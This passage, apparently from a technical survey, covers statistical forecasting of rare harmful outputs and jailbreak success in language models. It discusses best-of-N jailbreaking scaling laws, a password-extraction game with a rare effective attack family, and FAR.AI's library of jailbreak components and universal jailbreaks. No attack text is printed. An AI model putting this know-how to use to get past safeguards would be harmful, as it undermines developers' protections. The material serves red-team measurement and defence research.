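| Fit a generalized Pareto tail | Different noise, from estimating the shape | Smaller if the shape is right | No effect if evaluation missed the rare kind |
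| Add a constant learned from past forecasts | Removes the average bias if widths are similar | Removes the average error | Removes only the average gap |
| Replace n with nθ | Corrects the deployment maximum only | Shortens the extrapolation slightly | No effect on the gap |

For occupancy, the last change can make the forecast less accurate. If the evaluation set lacks a dangerous kind of query, the forecast is already too low, and a θ below 1 lowers it further.

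Clustering also makes occupancy errors more likely. If a dangerous kind of query makes up 0.32% of all queries, an evaluation set of 1,000 independent queries misses it about 4% of the time. A set made up of ten near-copies of each of 100 independent queries misses it about 73% of the time. Adjusting n can't correct for such a miss, because the dangerous kind is already absent from the data used to fit the line.

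If evaluation and deployment queries come from different distributions, a fourth term appears: the gap between the score that one query in n exceeds in evaluation and the score that one in n exceeds in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large even when the two distributions are almost identical by standard overall measures. Their example adds a high-scoring component that makes up two queries in every n.

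A bound on the tail is more useful. If high scores are at most c times as common in deployment as in evaluation, forecasting for cn queries instead of n accounts for the difference. In the running example, allowing for high scores to be ten times as common raises the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries from 0.87 to 0.96. The adjusted forecast is still subject to the usual rank noise and curvature, so it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

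### Toxic prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the tail line on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined p as the probability that a model's response begins with a word from a list of offensive words. The eleven models came from the open-weight families Qwen3, by Alibaba, and Gemma 3, by Google, and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model and deployment size, they repeated the forecast with 200 random draws of the evaluation and deployment sets.

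With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Within the Gemma family, the true risk was 55 times the forecast for the smallest model, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

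These factors overstate the typical error because they come from the deployment size where each model did worst. The evaluation set also had only 44 prompts, so the ten scores used to fit the line made up almost a quarter of it, and the line therefore describes fairly ordinary prompts. Either a heavy tail or a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set could have caused the underestimates.

Results differed with larger evaluation sets. With 5,000 evaluation and 50,000 deployment prompts from WildChat, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, which included response length and toxicity. For a closely related measure of offensive first words under the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast went from too low to too high as m grew. With n fixed at ten times m, it was 2.5 widths too low at m = 1,000, 0.35 widths too high at 5,000 and 3.4 widths too high at 25,000.

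Schwarzer and Niekum suspect the overestimates arise because several of these scores flatten near an upper limit. The line is fitted below the flat part and continues past it. Resampling may also explain part of the last overestimate. The deployment set of 250,000 was drawn from a pool of only 121,097 prompts, so it couldn't contain anything rarer than the pool's maximum.

They also tried to measure curvature separately, by fitting a curve to the scores around the one-in-m level. For response length, the estimated curvature term changed from −4.7 to +2.5 widths when they widened the range of scores used, while the total error stayed at about 1.9. A red team with a single evaluation set is even less likely to find out which term causes its errors, and therefore to know whether a correction for dependence would help.

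Real users' prompts must be somewhat dependent, since people repeat themselves and copy from each other. But the experiment removed exact duplicates and drew both sets at random from the whole pool, which breaks up most of the remaining clusters. Forecasting would be harder for a developer who tested the first 1,000 prompts from a few heavy users.

### A game with a rare family of attacks

Schwarzer and Niekum designed another experiment so that occupancy would matter. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a one-word password and told it never to reveal the word. They defined p as the probability that the next token would be the password. For each password, the prompts came from four moderately effective families and one very effective family, produced by automated search. The very effective family made up 0.32% of the prompts.

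Each test randomly split 935 prompts into an evaluation set of 44 and a deployment set of 891. Three of the prompts belonged to the effective family. The chance that all three end up in the deployment set is about 87%, so the evaluation set usually contains no example of the attacks that determine the worst case.

Calibration helped only a little. A correction fitted by comparing the forecast with the true maximum for each of 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven new passwords by a factor of less than six. A correction based on the forecast can remove an error that recurs across passwords, but the scores of ordinary prompts can't be used to predict how well the missing attacks will work against a new password.

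One variant of the game resembles a red team that relies on a single template. The researchers drew evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and deployment prompts only from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. This shows that forecasts can be much less accurate when all the evaluation prompts are of one kind, but the experiment changed the distribution of the prompts as well as their variety, so it does not isolate the effect of dependence.

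### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets, forecast the highest deployment scores, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. This training can reduce curvature by straightening the tail, and occupancy by lowering the scores of a rare family. It can also narrow the tail, which reduces the absolute size of rank noise.

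A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one early run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. With this restriction, training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

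Another experiment used a small agent trained to reach a goal in a grid while avoiding traps. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for higher reward. With calibration added to both, the error fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

The first attempt on toxic WildChat prompts damaged the models so badly that most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version, which limited how far the scores could move, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on WildChat and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered ordinary questions normally.

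A developer who trains against a risk score must also check that the score still measures risk. For example, a model could learn to leak the password later in its reply, where a score based on the first token would miss it. In 8,064 longer replies from each of the 4-billion-parameter models, the researchers found 388 leaks before training and none after.

### Forecasts from direct estimates of harm

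Most of these tests used the probability of a particular word or sentence as a stand-in for harm. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any response that an automated judge would call harmful. They altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled r responses from it, and computed

estimated p = (1/r) × sum of hᵢ × P(xᵢ)/P_unsafe(xᵢ).

Here hᵢ is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the ratio compares how likely the original and unsafe versions are to produce that response. This method, called importance sampling, gives the correct value on average.

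Suppose p is one in 10,000. Then 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses. If the unsafe version responds harmfully half the time, 500 of its samples contain about 250 harmful responses. Each has an average weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is near one in 10,000 and varies much less than it would with ordinary sampling.

The method works badly if the original model and the unsafe version are too different, because a few responses can then get very large weights. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the two versions' token probabilities, or by letting the original model finish a response that the unsafe version had started. They chose the settings automatically, using a sample of the queries.

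The estimates can be no more accurate than the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a query whose true p is one in a million will appear about a hundred times as risky as it is. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside red teams often lack.

To forecast risk on unseen queries, Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests and had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each in 25 ways. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to evaluation and 70% to deployment. They used the evaluation estimates to calculate the chance that the worst of n new queries would exceed various thresholds, and they report that the predictions were reliable.

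This result supports their estimates of p but does not test the Gumbel law, because they did not fit a tail and the whole deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

The experiment also does not test whether the forecast works for dependent queries, since its formula, 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, assumes independence. Each request had 25 rewrites, and the random split put an average of 7.5 of them in the evaluation set and 17.5 in the deployment set. The forecast was therefore for new wordings of requests that the evaluation set already covered. Queries drawn at random from one fixed pool also behave almost independently, even if many queries in the pool are closely related.

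Splitting the data by request would be a much harder test. Suppose two of the 309 requests are dangerous in all 25 wordings and the rest are safe. A random split of the rewrites would almost certainly put some dangerous ones in the evaluation set. If the researchers instead assigned 30% of the requests to evaluation, with all their rewrites, there would be a 49% chance that both dangerous requests ended up in deployment. In that case, the evaluation set would still contain more than 2,300 queries from about 93 requests, but the forecast would show no sign of danger.

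## Repeated attempts at the same harmful request

Attackers often keep trying one harmful request until the model complies. Each attempt either succeeds or fails. The largest of N such outcomes is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a red team has no tail to fit a Gumbel law to. Red teams instead report ASR@N, the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

Each request has a success rate p, the chance that one fresh attempt at it succeeds. If p is fixed and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. ASR@N is the average of this chance over all requests.

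Requests differ in difficulty, which makes the outcomes correlated. If the first attempt at a randomly chosen request succeeds, the request is probably an easy one, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed too. The covariance of two outcomes is the variance of p, and each outcome has variance p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success rate. The correlation is therefore

ρ = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

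Attempts at the same request are exchangeable, so this correlation never fades and the theorems for weak dependence don't apply.

The formula for N attempts holds only if p stays fixed. This excludes attackers who adapt to the model's earlier responses, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out. The N attempts must also be genuinely different, which *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking by counting distinct responses.

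### A Beta distribution of success rates

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), so α describes the hard requests, with p near 0, and β the easy ones, with p near 1. The mean is α/(α+β), and putting the variance into the formula above gives a correlation of

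ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

Call a request unbroken if no attempt at it has succeeded. The unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the Beta density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the integral is another Beta function:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β+N)/B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N the last ratio is close to N^(−α), so

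ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

For any single request, the chance that all N attempts fail falls exponentially with N. Averaged over requests, this chance falls only as a power of N, because the requests that have not succeeded after N attempts are mostly those with a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/N, and the share of such requests is proportional to N^(−α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues use in simulations, the average success rate is 9.1% and the correlation is about 0.19. For these values, the table compares N attempts at one randomly chosen request with N independent attempts, each at a newly drawn request. The last column gives the effective number of attempts, which is the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of at least one success.

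| Attempts N | Chance of a success, all at one request (ASR@N) | Chance of a success, each at a new request | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost 100% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 96% | almost 100% | 33 |

These figures come from the exact formula. At N = 10, the large-N formula gives 33% instead of the exact 41%, but for N of 100 or more it is within half a percentage point. Feng and colleagues also derive a correction for small N, which replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 and gives 41% at N = 10.

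The average success rate and the correlation don't determine ASR@N by themselves. If 35% of requests have a success rate of 0.26 and the rest are unbreakable, the average is again 9.1% and the correlation is again 0.19, but ASR@1,000 is 35% instead of 89%. To forecast ASR@N, a red team needs to know how many requests are very hard, and a correlation coefficient contains little information about that.

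### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

The power law was an experimental finding before it had this derivation. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, altering the text at random each time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR@N rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000. For many models the results followed

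−log(ASR@N) ≈ a·N^(−b).

When ASR@N is close to 1, its negative logarithm is nearly 1 − ASR@N, so b corresponds to α. Curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted ASR@10,000 for text with a mean error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same data to confirm that the failure rate on each request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. They also proved, under mild conditions, that the average failure rate across requests follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), as a Beta density can. This result explains why failure on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. Every request to that model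 had succeeded at least once within the attempt budget, so there was no tail of extremely hard requests.

Kazdan and colleagues explain that fitting a straight line to the logarithms forecasts poorly. The values of ASR@N at different N come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and their variances differ. A line fitted at small N may also follow a slope that does not last at larger N. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each request.

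Feng and colleagues use the same fit in a method they call SABER. They tested it on the 159 HarmBench requests with three automated attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges, which makes twelve combinations. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then drew m = 100 of those attempts per request at random and forecast

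ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@m)·(m/N)^α,

using the observed ASR@100 and the fitted α.

Their baseline treats each request's observed success rate, p, as exact and averages 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests. Because this allows for differences in difficulty, it forecasts better than a method that assumes independence. But if a request has no success in 100 attempts, the baseline sets its rate to zero and predicts that it will never succeed. In the worked example, 26% of requests survive 100 attempts, so the baseline would put ASR@1,000 at about 74% instead of 89%.

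SABER's forecasts of ASR@1,000 had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66.) The largest error was 6.05 points, and nine of the twelve forecasts were too low.

The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The fitted parameters imply correlations between 0.06 and 0.63, although all twelve combinations used the same requests. A correlation measured for one combination therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

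Attacks can also change places as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, one attack had a fitted average success rate of 27% and an α of 0.16, while another had 15% and 0.37. The second attack overtook the first at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of requests compared with 75%. A larger α means faster growth in the long run. (Feng and colleagues say the reverse at one point, which contradicts their formula.)

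Since α describes how requests differ, the number of requests matters more than the number of attempts at each. With 10,000 attempts in total and the worked example's parameters, Feng and colleagues found that the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. In their tests on real models, reducing the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the mean error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

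### Whether the power law lasts

Two accounts from 2026 challenge the idea that the unbroken share keeps falling as a fixed power of N.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, argue that a strong attack can leave every request with at least some minimum success rate. If that floor is 1 − e^(−μ), the unbroken share behaves like

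1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

It falls roughly as a power of N until N reaches about 1/μ, and then exponentially. Halder and colleagues found this change when they attacked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the curve for a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

Even a tiny floor has a large effect after enough attempts. Adding μ = 0.001 to the worked example would lower the unbroken share from 10.6% to 3.9% at 1,000 attempts, and from 4.2% to 0.0002% at 10,000.

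*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) proposes a different explanation, based on physicists' trap models of glass. It treats a refusal as a barrier that each attempt has a chance p of crossing. A request's average barrier is −log p, which varies between requests roughly like a normal variable with standard deviation σ. A request usually survives N attempts if its barrier is higher than log N. Because a normal tail gets steeper further out, the share of requests still unbroken falls more and more steeply on a log-log plot. The downward slope at a given N, called the local exponent, rises roughly like (log N)/σ², so the decline doesn't follow a fixed power law.

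Biroli tested this on 400 requests from AdvBench with two Qwen2.5 models. Biroli fitted the trap model and a Beta distribution to at most 100 variations of each request, then used the fits to forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. The trap model's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models, while the Beta forecasts were typically off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. Most of these attempts added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker can't do. A smaller run that used altered text instead supported the same distribution shapes.

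Biroli offers another explanation for the bend. With K requests, the unbroken share is an average of K exponentials. After enough attempts, the hardest request dominates that average, and the share falls as (1 − p_min)^N / K, where N is the number of attempts per request and p_min is the lowest success rate in the set. If every request in a finite set is breakable, the curve must become exponential, even if success rates in the wider population have no lower bound above zero. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the bend came later in larger subsets.

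The local exponent is another test. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share up to 5,000 attempts, so the hardest request can't explain the rise in the last two columns below. Those columns use two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the stricter HarmBench classifier.

| Attempts N | Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Measured with Granite | Measured with HarmBench |
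|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The measured exponent rises by 0.11 to 0.16 each time N roughly triples, as it would if it grew with log N. In the formula of Halder and colleagues, the local exponent is ν + μN, so the part due to the floor would triple at each step. For this model, the trap model fits better than a fixed power law or a floor. A rising exponent would also explain why most of SABER's forecasts were too low, since SABER keeps α constant beyond the observed attempts.

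These results don't refute the floor in general. Biroli did not reanalyse the data from Halder and colleagues, who used optimised text in their strong attacks. The trap model covers only attacks that vary each request independently at random, and Biroli tested it only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

Judge errors can also create a false floor. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a request that the model always refuses still has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 1,000 attempts. The curve then bends exactly as if μ were 0.001. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 50 unaltered requests. They found an ASR of 100% when they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 50% when they used a stricter evaluator.

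Biroli checked 500 responses from the smaller Qwen model by hand and estimated that only 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 checked responses that only Granite had flagged were harmful. With Granite's grades, the curve for this model bends after about 100 attempts, so the bend mostly reflects Granite's errors on the hardest requests. With HarmBench's grades, Biroli's fit predicts the bend at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the experiment.

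To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need many more requests and reliable grades on the hardest ones. If the bend comes from the limited number of requests, adding requests should make it appear after more attempts. In the Beta example, going from 40 requests to 160 would move the bend from roughly 51,000 attempts to 1.6 million. If there is a real floor, the bend should stay near 1/μ regardless of the number of requests. The experiment should include the strong attacks for which Halder and colleagues reported a bend, and researchers should check the apparent successes on the requests that took the most attempts.

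Researchers can distinguish the Beta distribution from the trap model just by measuring the local exponent while many requests are still unbroken and seeing whether it levels off or keeps rising.

Some requests may have a success rate of exactly zero, in which case ASR@N levels off below 100%. When Biroli required both judges to agree, 43 of the 400 requests had no successes in 10,000 attempts each on the larger Qwen model. By the rule of three, this shows only that each of those requests probably has a success rate below 3 in 10,000.

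### Where the Gumbel law still applies

A correction for weak dependence replaces N with θN for some constant extremal index θ. No constant fits the worked example, because the effective number of attempts is 0.55N at N = 10 but about 0.02N at N = 1,000. A red team that estimated θ from ten attempts per request would forecast an ASR@1,000 of almost 100%, when the true value is 89%.

Averaging over requests solves this problem, and it also covers attempts spread over several requests. For r attempts at each of K independently drawn requests, the chance of at least one success is

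1 − (1 − ASR@r)^K.

In the example, 100 attempts at one request have a 74% chance of at least one success, while ten attempts at each of ten requests have a 99.5% chance. A forecast of aggregate risk therefore needs an assumption about how attackers will divide their attempts among requests.

The Gumbel law can still describe the highest success rate among many requests. When Beta-distributed success rates are converted to elicitation scores, their tail line is straight with slope −β near p = 1, by the earlier argument for densities of this form. The highest score among independently drawn requests therefore follows a Gumbel law with width 1/β. In the example, one request in 159 has a success rate above 0.60, and one in 10,000 has a rate above 0.85.

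This maximum depends on the easiest requests, while ASR@N at large N depends on the hardest, so Biroli's evidence against a fixed power law is not evidence against a Gumbel tail. A good Beta fit isn't strong evidence for a Gumbel tail either, because few requests in a typical test set have success rates near 1.

Different wordings of one request form a similar mixture. For a typical request on the smaller Qwen model, Biroli fitted a Beta(0.41, 8) distribution to the success rates of the wordings. With those parameters, 100 responses to a single wording have a 66% chance of including a success, while one response to each of 100 wordings has a 99% chance.

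The fitted distribution would also give a Gumbel tail for the most effective variation of one request. But the trap model puts a hard ceiling on how well any variation can work, about 0.16 for a typical request on the AI model tested. With this ceiling, the limit law is Weibull, and a tail line would overestimate the worst case. Biroli used the smoother Beta distribution because the ceiling is hard to estimate from data, so the fit doesn't determine which law applies.

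## How dependent red-team attempts are in practice

A red team rarely knows how quickly the dependence between its attempts fades, but it can often judge from how it produced the attempts whether weak dependence is plausible. It has little other evidence, because no published study appears to have estimated the extremal index, θ, for red-team attempts. The nearest recent work is in control engineering. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) derives θ for a controlled system in which one large shock keeps several later steps high, then uses it to correct the risk limit at each step. The derivation needs equations for how a shock carries from one step to the next, which red teams don't have for their logs.

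### Four ways to produce attempts

The simplest method is to sample each query separately from one fixed generator, as Jones and colleagues did in their misuse tests. For a fixed model, the scores are then independent and θ is 1. The formula F(u)ⁿ still holds if some queries repeat by chance, because F already reflects how often the generator produces each query.

Many benchmarks instead combine a list of requests with a list of attack techniques. MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*, for example, describes an industry benchmark that applies publicly known attacks to test prompts. The lists tend to be short. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a study of how to estimate rare jailbreaks, the public collection JailbreakBench supplies only about 200 distinct behaviours, half of which are harmless counterparts. Adding variants brought the total to about 2,000, still too few to represent the diversity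 of a real deployment.

Whether this reuse breaks weak dependence depends on which attackers the forecast covers. If attackers in deployment will draw from the same lists, each technique's strength against a fixed model is a constant, and freshly drawn combinations of technique and request are independent. If attackers will use other techniques, the listed ones are only a sample, and all attempts with one technique depend on how strong it happens to be. With 23 equally common techniques, an attempt shares its technique with about one in 23 of the others. That proportion stays the same as the log grows, so the dependence doesn't fade.

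In human campaigns, attempts can also be correlated because the same person made them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes about 40,000 attacks, each rated for success by the person who carried it out, so one person's attempts can share both a style and a grading standard. If 400 people made 100 attempts each, and any two results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 40,000 attempts would give an estimate of the average success rate about as precise as one from 3,700 independent attempts. Leadbetter's condition for distant attempts could still hold, since each person contributes a small part of the log, but it would fail if everyone copied the same successful idea.

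*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that automated attacks find. A tail line fitted to a human campaign therefore describes only human attempts, even if those attempts are nearly independent.

An automated search uses the model's earlier responses to choose its next query, so its attempts are dependent and their distribution shifts. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), automated attackers tended to move from topics where they had little success to easier ones. When a search derives new prompts from old ones, its attempts also have the hierarchical correlation described earlier.

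| How the red team produces attempts | What the attempts share | Is weak dependence satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from a fixed generator | Nothing that varies, if the forecast is about the same model and generator | Satisfied |
| Variants built from shared components | Techniques, wording and requests | Doubtful: it holds for fresh random combinations of the same components, but not for forecasts about other techniques |
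| Human campaigns | Authors, copied ideas and sometimes graders | Doubtful |
| Automated search that uses earlier responses | The whole history of the search | Violated within a search |

### FAR.AI's library of 67 components

A large recent test shows how these designs differ on the same models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a report by the AI-risk research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks leading models by how well their safeguards resist misuse. The team assembled 67 components of known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The components are 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 optional additions, 17 transformations of the content and 6 follow-up messages. They combine into more than 10⁸ possible variants.

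The researchers tested 1,000 random variants and 500 that an experienced red-teamer specified by hand. They spread both sets roughly evenly over the 23 core strategies. For the random set, a program chose the other components independently and uniformly. The red-teamer reused components that had worked well and left out those that seemed weak.

Each variant was first tested on 40 harmful requests, eight in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Variants that worked on at least half of a domain's eight requests were tested on 24 others, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the domain's full set of 72. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

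| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Expert rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a total of several hundred thousand prompts, with 60,000 per model in the first stage. Those 60,000 come from only 1,500 variants, each tried on 40 requests, so a forecaster who entered m = 60,000 would treat all 40 results from a variant as independent.

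The random variants are close to independent draws, and spreading them evenly over the strategies makes the estimated share of universal jailbreaks slightly more precise. But the expert variants all reflect one red-teamer's judgement, so they show what that person can do, not how much experts vary.

The last column of the table measures a change of distribution. A forecaster could allow for this change by forecasting for cn queries instead of n, as described earlier. For a forecast from random variants to cover this one expert, c would need to be at least 12 for Grok 4.5 and at least 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those ratios apply only at the 75% threshold. A modest correction for clustering would matter little compared with factors of this size.

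Random and expert variants tended to succeed in the same domains. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already found. Some correlation was likely anyway, because both searches used the same components, requests and graders. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the rates, so it supports using random search to find a model's weakest domain but not to predict how often an expert will succeed there.

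For the two models with no observed universal jailbreaks, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of 0.3% of random variants, or up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 10⁸ possible variants. This limit applies only to combinations of these 67 components. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

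### How many different jailbreaks there are

Ten successful variants might exploit ten weaknesses or be ten versions of the same trick. Timm and colleagues adjust for this when they estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They give each variant v a weight w_v, its estimated chance of passing both a cheap screen on eight requests and a confirmation test with 103 attempts. The effective sample size is then

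N_eff = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw).

The matrix R gives the overlap between every pair of variants. The overlap is the number of components the two variants share, divided by the number that appear in either, not counting components that all variants contain. It is 1 if the two have the same components and 0 if they have none in common.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the outcomes of all variants had the same variance σ² and R contained their true correlations, their weighted average would have variance σ² × wᵀRw/(Σw)². An average of N independent outcomes has variance σ²/N, and setting the two variances equal gives N = N_eff. N_eff therefore describes the information in an average, and it generally differs from nθ, which describes the maximum.

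With equal weights and the same overlap r between every pair, k successful variants have an effective sample size of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten variants with no overlap count as ten, ten with an overlap of 0.5 count as 1.8, and ten with identical components count as one. The researchers also compute the effective sample size with all overlaps set to zero, divide it by N_eff to get a redundancy factor, and multiply the estimated cost by that factor. They don't publish the redundancy factors, so readers can't tell whether the 63 random jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 exploit many weaknesses or only a few.

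Overlap in components can be a poor proxy for correlation in outcomes. Two variants that share no components may exploit the same weakness, while changing a single component may decide whether a variant works. The researchers also found that some components raise success rates across models and domains, while others help only in some. The same overlap can therefore come with a high correlation on one model and a low correlation on another.

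The proxy also assigns a positive correlation to independently drawn variants, because they usually share some components, whereas independent outcomes have a correlation of zero. If each of the 21 optional additions appeared in half of the variants, for instance, two random variants would have an average overlap of about a quarter. The effective sample size, N_eff, could then never exceed about 4, and 63 equally weighted jailbreaks would count as 3.8. But 1,000 independent variants are still 1,000 independent draws for estimating how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool, so replacing m with N_eff in a forecast for the same pool would be a mistake.

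Every variant faced the same 40 requests on each model, so one could check the proxy by comparing the overlap between two variants with the correlation between their results. If the two were clearly related, a forecaster could replace R with estimated correlations.

### Universal jailbreaks as evidence of dependence

FAR.AI calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key" in its announcement. Such jailbreaks are evidence that attempts using the same variant on different requests are strongly dependent.

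If all attempts on a model succeeded independently with probability 0.5, a variant would work on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests about once in 78,000 trials. With 1,000 variants and five domains, the expected number of universal jailbreaks would be 0.06, but the researchers found 63 on Grok 4.5.

A higher success rate alone cannot explain the 63. Without dependence, the rate would have to be about 62%, and about 86% of variants would then pass the screen by succeeding on at least four of eight requests. But Timm and colleagues' estimates of an attacker's costs on Grok 4.5 with and without the screen imply that only about 7% to 15% of random variants would pass in the four domains where they found universal jailbreaks. So variants differ greatly in strength, and a variant that is strong on one request tends to be strong on others.

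The formula for repeated attempts at one request also gives this dependence if p is a variant's success rate across requests. Suppose 6% of variants succeed on 80% of requests and the rest succeed on 5%. The average success rate is then 9.5%, and two attempts that use the same variant on different requests have a correlation of 0.37.

With dependence this strong, approximations that assume weak dependence fail when applied to single attempts. The Chen-Stein bound, for example, works only when successes mostly occur alone, but when a universal jailbreak succeeds on one request in a domain, it also succeeds on at least 53 of the other 71. A forecaster can avoid the problem by giving each variant a single score, such as its success rate over all requests, and forecasting the highest score among new variants. The sample size is then the number of variants.

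The counts are probably too low. The researchers checked their automated graders against people and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of successes. If the graders missed the same share for every variant, a variant that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and fall short of the threshold. These errors affect all requests in a similar way, so testing more requests does not remove them.

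Universal jailbreaks also make attempts dependent in deployment, because if many users copy one, their attempts succeed or fail together. Many simultaneous successes are then much more likely than with the same number of independent attempts, though the chance of at least one success is no higher. Neither the worst-query risk nor the aggregate risk measures the danger of many simultaneous successes.

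### Repeats that are not new attempts

Researchers can also misjudge dependence because of how they run an experiment. *Depth, Not Breadth*, from July 2026, describes such an error in its own first results. The researchers had recorded 100 responses to each request and counted them as 100 attempts. But one of their methods always produced the same query for a given request, and they had set the model to choose the most likely next token every time. That method's responses to a request differed only because of tiny numerical differences from how the computer grouped its calculations, so the researchers described them as "one attempt replicated".

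Every stored response was genuine, so nobody could have spotted the error by reading them one at a time. The researchers switched the model to random sampling and ran the whole experiment again. In the new main results, the typical number of distinct responses per request was 97 to 100 out of 100.

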